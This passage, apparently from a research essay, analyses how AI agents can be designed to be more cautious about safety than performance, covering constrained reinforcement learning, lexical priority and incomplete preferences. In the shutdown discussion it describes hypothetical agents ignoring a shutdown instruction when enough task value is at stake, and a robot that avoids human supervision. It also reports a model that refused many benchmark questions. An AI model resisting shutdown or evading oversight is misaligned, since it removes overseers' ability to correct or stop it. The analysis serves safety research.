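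where β sets the width of the margin of error, C depends on how strongly small changes affect what happens next, and Γ measures how hard the environment is to learn. When β and Γ grow slowly enough, the average regret and shortfall per episode fall towards zero. But the bounds are loose for long tasks. If β × C is 2, ten extra steps multiply them by more than a thousand. DOPE's guarantee is also stricter about harm, since it allows no policy that breaks the limit.

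In tests with an adversary disturbing the motion, RHC-UCRL learned to balance a pole on a cart and to keep a pendulum upright while staying within its safety limits. An earlier version without the safety requirement exceeded the limit in the cart task after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. In the pendulum task, it earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but remained unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues compared RHC-UCRL only with this version, so the tests do not show how much an algorithm gains over other safe algorithms by planning for an adversary.

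### A means of learning or a lasting preference

The plant's valves show what happens to both attitudes as data arrive. Suppose the controller's best estimate of the chance of state 1 stays at one half, with a margin of error of 3 ÷ √n after n observations. The table gives the split agent's scores for 100-unit bets on state 1. The last column gives the largest amount by which a safety bet could beat the performance bet in every state and still be rejected.

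| Observations | Plausible chance of state 1 | Safety bet | Performance bet | Possible loss in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 80 | up to 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 47 | 53 | up to 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.497 to 0.503 | 49.7 | 50.3 | up to 0.6 |

So even a lasting preference for hope about performance matters less as the agent learns. This preference and optimism as a means of learning lead to different behaviour when there is nothing left to gain from information. If the plant will close tomorrow, trying an unfamiliar setting today cannot improve any later choice, so an optimistic learner has no reason to favour that setting. ORAC's schedule removes its optimism in just this way. The split agent would be as hopeful on the last day as on the first, because it likes ambiguous chances of performance for their own sake.

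The standard of success also differs. Regret compares the expected rewards that policies earn in the real environment, so an algorithm gets no credit for a hopeful forecast that turns out to be wrong. Ordinary expected-reward maximisers can use optimism as a practical rule for exploring, whereas the split agent counts the hopeful forecast as part of what makes a prospect good.

An agent with low regret can still make the split agent's mistakes. If the controller kept facing the worst choices that the table allows, its total loss would grow with the square root of the number of choices, the same rate that DOPE's guarantee permits. The average loss per choice would approach zero, but the early losses would still have happened.

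### When data are scarce or go out of date

Early in training, LAMBDA can approximate the split agent's reasoning. To find a policy within the limit, it subtracts from its reward estimate a penalty that grows as the highest plausible cost rises further above the limit. Suppose each unit of cost above the limit currently lowers the score by one unit, and the agent compares two plans whose highest plausible costs both exceed the limit.

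| Plan | Reward in models 1 and 2 | Cost in models 1 and 2 | Reward minus cost | Highest reward minus highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 and −100 | −100 |
| Bold | 100 and 0 | 101 and 101 | −1 and −101 | −1 |

At this exchange rate, the careful plan is one unit better than the bold plan in both models, but the bold plan gets the higher score. This ranking is provisional, because LAMBDA keeps raising the penalty while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. But the robot acts on its current policy while LAMBDA is still adjusting the penalty, and may cause harm during that time.

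DOPE avoids this by using its safe baseline policy until it has enough data, which can take a long time. Bura and colleagues derive a number of episodes on the order of S² × A × H⁴ ÷ (limit − b)². Their streaming task has 21 situations (S), two actions (A) and ten steps (H), so it would need about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A controller that makes one major choice a year would never complete that many.

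Learning also does not protect an agent from mistakes it cannot undo. Cohen and Hutter point out that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment, because some contain traps. An agent that falls into a trap on its first attempt has no later episodes to make up the loss. Optimism about reward carries this risk too, since an action that looks like an opportunity may close off every good option later.

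If the environment keeps changing, the margin of error may never disappear. The guarantees for DOPE and RHC-UCRL assume that the environment's rules stay the same, even if an adversary's behaviour does not. Suppose the valves wear unpredictably, so only the last 100 observations are still relevant. The plausible chance of state 1 then stays between 0.2 and 0.8, however long the plant runs. A controller that keeps adding an optimistic estimate of performance to a pessimistic estimate of safety can go on losing up to 60 units in every state. Its optimism may still be useful because there is always something new to learn, but its choices are as incoherent as those of an agent with a lasting preference.

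### What language models do with gambles

Language models learn their attitudes to uncertainty in training, rather than having a designer specify them as formulas. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes in nine models by offering each a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount to find the point at which each model stopped choosing the gamble and took the sure amount instead. A model is risk-averse if it switches at a sure amount below the gamble's expected value.

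Some models were more cautious on behalf of people. The table shows their switching points for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, where the tokens had no stated use. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a switching point of 9.5 counts as neutral.

| Model | Choosing for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
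| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |

The discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash applied for risk also grew with the stake, from about 5 per cent for gambles with an expected value of $10 to about 15 per cent at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues then made the tokens determine something specific, such as extra computing power or how strongly someone would steer a model towards helpful behaviour. Nearly all the reliable changes were towards caution, and several models were more cautious about steering than about computing power.

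Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, on subjects ranging from medicine and pensions to an AI system's own autonomy. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the numbers, they first measured how each model responded to bare gambles of different sizes and spreads. After this adjustment, nine of the 13 scenarios made Opus 5 more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each changed noticeably only on the pension investment. They suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value and choose by it. Claude Opus 5.5 was left out of this analysis because it refused so many questions.

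The benchmark therefore partly separates kinds of stake, but not in a way that would identify a split agent. It states all the odds, so it measures attitudes to risk and not to ambiguity. It also doesn't separate caution from how much a model values the payoff. In one scenario, Opus 5 chose to make 14 out of 100 decisions without human review rather than accept a gamble with even odds of 80 or 10. Its stated reason was that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, so its choice may not reflect its attitude to risk. No scenario required a model to weigh uncertain safety against uncertain performance.

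Tak and colleagues did offer a language model bets with unknown odds, but with only one kind of prize. A researcher could combine the two methods by having a model choose between a bet on a fair coin and a bet with unknown odds. The prize would first be a gain in safety, and then a gain in performance that the model values equally when both gains are certain. A model that chose the coin for safety and the unknown odds for performance would be choosing as the split agent does.

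## Which designs give extra caution about safety without these faults?

The split agent goes wrong because it judges each value separately, so a designer could build the extra caution into another part of the agent. Attaching the caution to sources of uncertainty works only if the designer knows in advance which sources can cause harm. The designer could instead build it into the utility function, the agent's attitude to its total utility, a limit on harm, or the way the agent ranks the two values.

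### Curved utility

An expected-utility maximiser can be more cautious about safety than about performance. Suppose its utility is

- utility = √safety + performance

A bet of 100 units of safety on a fair coin then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as a sure 25 units. The same bet with 100 units of performance is worth a sure 50. The agent passes every test of coherence. It still prefers 100 units of performance in state 1 to 101 units of safety in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2, but this is no longer a mistake, because it now ranks 100 units of performance well above 101 units of safety.

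This agent has no special caution about unknown odds. If it gives state 1 an even chance, it also values a safety bet on the valves at 25 units, however little it knows about them. It values known and unknown odds differently only when many units of safety depend on the same unknown. Suppose 100 plants each have one unit of safety at stake, and the valves have either a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of working in every plant, with both equally likely. The agent values this at about 44.8 sure units, compared with 49.9 if each plant's unit depended on its own coin toss. If the units were performance instead of safety, it would value both bets at 50. So ordinary expected utility produces some of the caution the designer wanted, but only for risks with a common cause.

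The curve also changes how much the agent cares about safety. The first unit of safety is worth one unit of performance, but the hundredth is worth only 0.05. Multiplying the safety term by 20 would make every unit count for more, but the safety bet would still be worth only 25 sure units. If each unit protects one worker, the agent cares 20 times as much about the first worker as about the hundredth. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith objects that a similar scheme, in which each extra headache counts for less than the one before, places different values on different people's wellbeing.

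### More caution when the total is low

An ambiguity-averse agent can also become more cautious as its situation gets worse. In the smooth model, this happens if φ is the square root and the agent applies it to the expected total of safety and performance. Suppose a new process will reduce the plant's total below its usual level if the valves do not suit the process. Of two equally trusted engineers, one puts the chance that the valves suit the process at 0.2 and the other at 0.8.

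| Usual total | Possible loss | Expected totals | Score | Deduction for ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 920 or 980 | 949.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 280 or 820 | 514.6 | 35.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 or 180 | 148.5 | 1.5 |

This agent respects statewise dominance, because a prospect with a higher total in every state has a higher expected total under each engineer's distribution. It deducts very little for the small loss in the first row but 35.4 units for the disaster in the second. It would deduct the same amount if the process could ruin a year's output without hurting anyone, so it seems cautious about safety only when the only possible disasters are accidents. It also deducts about six times as much for a 100-unit loss when its usual total is 200 as when it is 1,000, so a good year for output would make it less careful about the same leak.

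Like any ambiguity-averse agent, this one can reverse its plans as it learns. It cannot avoid these reversals by working backwards from a rectangular set of priors, because that method rules out the square-root φ.

### A limit on expected cost

Many safe-learning algorithms treat safety as a limit on expected cost, averaged over everything that might happen, so a plan can satisfy the limit even though some of its steps do not. Suppose the limit is 1 unit, and a plan has a one-half chance of reaching a point where the agent takes an action that costs 2, and no other costs. The plan's expected cost is 1, so the agent may adopt it, but if it reaches that point and applies the limit again, it must refuse the action. The controller that tossed a coin each morning to set the plant's speed has the same problem on fast days, when the chance of a leak exceeds its limit.

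A limit can also forbid in advance a choice that it would allow later. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, argued that limits on expected frequencies can therefore conflict with Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at every point the plan reaches. In Haviv's example, an agent has an even chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it chooses between a region where it earns $10 a step and one where it earns $20 a step but spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. Planning to choose the $20 region would bring that share to 15 per cent, so the agent must plan to choose the $10 region. Yet if the agent reaches the choice, the $20 region is within the limit, because the expected share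 from then on is only 10 per cent.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the agent has used up part of its allowance by the time it chooses. Its limit is then 5 per cent, and the original plan is still best. They concede that this makes the limit depend on a region the agent can no longer enter, and they give an example of how strange the results can be. Someone who might win the lottery wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30 per cent. If their chance of winning is below one in 11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke after such an unlikely event barely affects the average.

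*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes an agent that treats its remaining cost budget as part of its situation. At any later point, its expected cost from then on stays within the remaining budget, so it does not need to apply the original limit again. But tracking a budget cannot prevent mistakes in a single choice.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Highest expected cost | Highest expected performance |
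|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | cost 0, performance 5 | cost 0, performance 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | cost 1.2, performance 10 | cost 0, performance 4 | 0.96 | 8.8 |

An agent that is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about performance chooses the gamble. If it knew the state, it would always choose the steady plan instead, because the gamble exceeds the limit in state 1 and the steady plan performs better at no cost in state 2. The agent therefore violates statewise dominance, and would give up to 3.8 units of performance to avoid an inspection that reveals the state.

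The limit causes the fault because it lets the agent offset a breach in one state against unused allowance in the other. Optimism doesn't cause it, because the gamble's lowest expected performance is 5.2, which is also more than 5. Ambiguity doesn't cause it either, because the agent would make the same choice if it knew that the odds were even.

### A limit that holds in every state

A stricter rule rejects any plan that would exceed the limit in some state, and ranks the remaining plans by performance. This rule respects statewise dominance. Suppose plan X has a better outcome than plan Y in every state, and Y always stays within the limit. The agent ranks every outcome within the limit above every outcome that exceeds it, so X must also stay within the limit. X then performs better than Y in every state, so it gets the higher score whether the agent is pessimistic or optimistic about performance.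 A designer can therefore combine this limit with maxmax for performance.

The limit does not cause reversals either. Chong and colleagues point out that a plan satisfies such a limit at the start if and only if it satisfies the limit at every point the plan can reach. Inspections also become more useful, because the agent could plan to use equipment that is dangerous only in state 1 if an inspection rules out that state. The agent's optimism about performance could still make it reverse plans in the three-colour urn, unless its prior set were rectangular.

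The two kinds of limit can lead to very different behaviour. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a policy that respects a limit on expected cost has a one-in-four chance of running up twice that cost. Halving the limit would prevent this, but the policy would then earn no reward.

However, a limit that holds in every state forbids any plan that could breach it, however unlikely the breach or large the benefit. It treats a known one-in-a-billion chance of a breach like an unknown chance, so it is not really a form of ambiguity aversion. In Haviv's example, no plan satisfies such a limit, because the process may enter the region with 20 per cent bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the agent's decisions can affect, which would let the agent choose the $20 region. This would help a plant controller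 less, since almost everything it does could affect the chance of a leak.

The rule also makes the agent indifferent to safety within the limit. If the limit is 1, the agent will accept a safety loss of 0.9 for a tiny gain in performance. The designer could have the agent rank the permitted plans by their total of safety and performance, but the agent would then need a single attitude to uncertainty about that total.

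Another way to relax the rule is to allow breaches with a small probability, such as 10 per cent. But the agent may then violate dominance again. Suppose state 1 has a known 5 per cent chance and the gamble yields 100 units of performance there instead of 10. The gamble's expected performance is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 = 8.8, so the agent chooses it over the steady plan, although it ranks the gamble's outcome lower than the steady plan's in both states. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds that once the agent has breached such a limit, it has no reason to avoid further breaches.

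### Absolute priority for safety

An agent can also give safety lexical priority, comparing prospects by safety first and using performance only to break ties. It can then use maxmin for safety and maxmax for performance and still respect dominance, as long as every distribution in its prior set gives every state a positive probability.

To see why, suppose X is better than Y in every state. X has at least as much safety as Y in every state. If X has more safety in some state, its worst-case safety is higher. If X and Y have the same safety in every state, X must have better performance in every state, so its best-case performance is higher. The agent also keeps its plans if its prior set is rectangular for what it will learn. Like the split agent, it would bet on the coin when the prize is safety and on state 1 when the prize is performance. It avoids the split agent's mistakes because it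 would not give up a unit of safety for any amount of performance.

Lexical priority gives up the usual continuity axiom, which says that for any good, middling and terrible outcomes, some gamble between the good and terrible ones is exactly as good as the middling one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) replace this with an axiom called Safety First, under which even the smallest chance of the terrible outcome makes a gamble worse than any safe one. The agent prefers whichever option is more likely to stay safe, and considers expected reward only when those probabilities are equal. In a route-planning example, an agent with a fixed penalty for risk cuts through a danger zone to save distance, whereas a lexical agent goes around it.

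Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if a lexical agent discounts the future, it has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point. An agent with a limit on expected cost may have no such policy, because it violates independence as well as continuity. Their agents know the odds, so this result concerns consistency under risk, not ambiguity.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an agent needs lexical priority to obey a shutdown instruction reliably. In an Archimedean ranking, enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. Suppose obeying the instruction is worth 100 units and ignoring it lets the agent gain 30 more units per task. With four tasks left, the agent would gain 120 units by ignoring the instruction, which outweighs the 100 for obeying. Giving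 obedience a higher finite value would only raise the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Giving it infinite utility would not work either, because the agent could not compare two ways of obeying that both had infinite utility. With lexical priority, obedience outweighs any number of tasks, and the agent can still compare ways of obeying.

The number of tasks matters less if their total value has an upper limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals, such as keeping the off switch working, above usefulness by giving them much larger weights. A large finite weight can be enough here, since usefulness is bounded and the switch either works or does not. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies lexical priority to severe environmental harms, where safety is a matter of probability rather than a clear-cut state.

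### Paralysis

Absolute priority can paralyse an agent when every action carries some risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives a goal absolute priority has three ways of treating a risk to it:

- *Tolerate no risk*: a court that must never punish an innocent person could never convict anyone.
- *Act only on certainty*: the priority would hardly ever apply, since almost nothing is certain.
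- *Set a threshold*: each of two actions may be acceptable when both together are not.

For example, a controller with a threshold of 1 per cent could approve either of two independent repairs that each have a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a leak, but not both, because the chance that at least one causes a leak is about 1.2 per cent.

A lexical agent like the one Shakerinava and colleagues describe can still choose when every option is risky. Smith describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have chances of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If death had infinite disutility, all three drugs would have the same expected utility. An agent that instead compares probabilities of survival chooses the third. But two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so performance would hardly ever affect the agent's choices. For example, it would shut the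 plant down for a year to lower the chance of a leak from 0.00002 to 0.00001 per cent.

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) argues that lexical priorities can still give satisfactory guidance, and proposes ignoring negligible risks. Smith builds on this proposal but would judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable. This might let the controller run the plant, but the designer would have to decide which leaks count as abnormal.

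Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off. Their defence works best for a few clear commands and does not extend to plant safety in general, where the controller must choose between many small and uncertain risks. Shakerinava and colleagues also recommend lexical objectives only where people cannot trade one goal against another, and expect such cases to be less common in practice.

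### Leaving some options unranked

An agent with incomplete preferences, like Nehring's, needs neither a single probability nor an absolute priority. In the plant, it would have no preference between the control software and the routine repair, because the software is worth between 3.2 and 12.8 units and the repair is worth 5.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems should allow for such gaps in people's preferences. If a system forces someone to choose between options they can't compare, they may answer differently each time and seem irrational. A robot that is certain of that person's values would then calculate that it does better by acting without consulting them. Letting people say that they can't compare two options removes this reason to avoid supervision. This argument supports representing gaps in human preferences, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent without a way to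 choose.

The agent still needs a way to choose when it has no preference. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current agents cannot recognise when two options are incomparable. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds one option better or both equal. A different method lists every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but it would list eating a piece of cake alongside preventing the Holocaust, because each does better on one objective. Wang suggests testing whether two options are comparable by slightly improving one. If they were equally good, the agent would then prefer the improved option, but if it could not compare them, it might still have no preference.

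It is reasonable to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but Wang considers it inappropriate to do so in a case like that of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. People often settle such choices by deliberating until they form a preference. Wang doubts that AI agents can do the same without the autonomy to change their own objectives, which designers may not want to grant. An agent could ask a human instead, but Wang thinks this is insufficient in many settings.

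Gaps can also make an agent perform worse. Elliott Thornley and colleagues train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that the agents have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises this approach using a game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that existing arguments about shutdown justify it.

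A designer who wants extra caution about safety could use the split agent's scores only where its preferences leave a gap:

1. *Elimination*: discard any prospect if another has a higher expected total under every distribution in the prior set.
2. *Choice*: choose the remaining prospect with the highest split score.

This agent would choose the coin when betting for safety and state 1 when betting for performance. But it would never choose B (100 units of performance in state 1 and nothing in state 2) when it could have A (101 units of safety in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2), because the first step would discard B.

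The agent's choices can still form a circle. It chooses A over B, B over a sure 50 units of safety, and the sure 50 units over A. A trader could move it from A to the sure 50, then to B and back to A, taking half a unit of performance for each swap. The agent would end up with A again, but with 1.5 fewer units of performance in every state.

Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down would stop the agent at the second swap, because B minus the fees is worse than the A it gave up. The agent would keep its 50 units of safety and lose only half a unit of performance, so it would not be worse off in every state than if it had kept A. But an agent that had never been offered A would still swap the sure 50 units for B, so an engineer would need to know what an agent had turned down to predict its choices.
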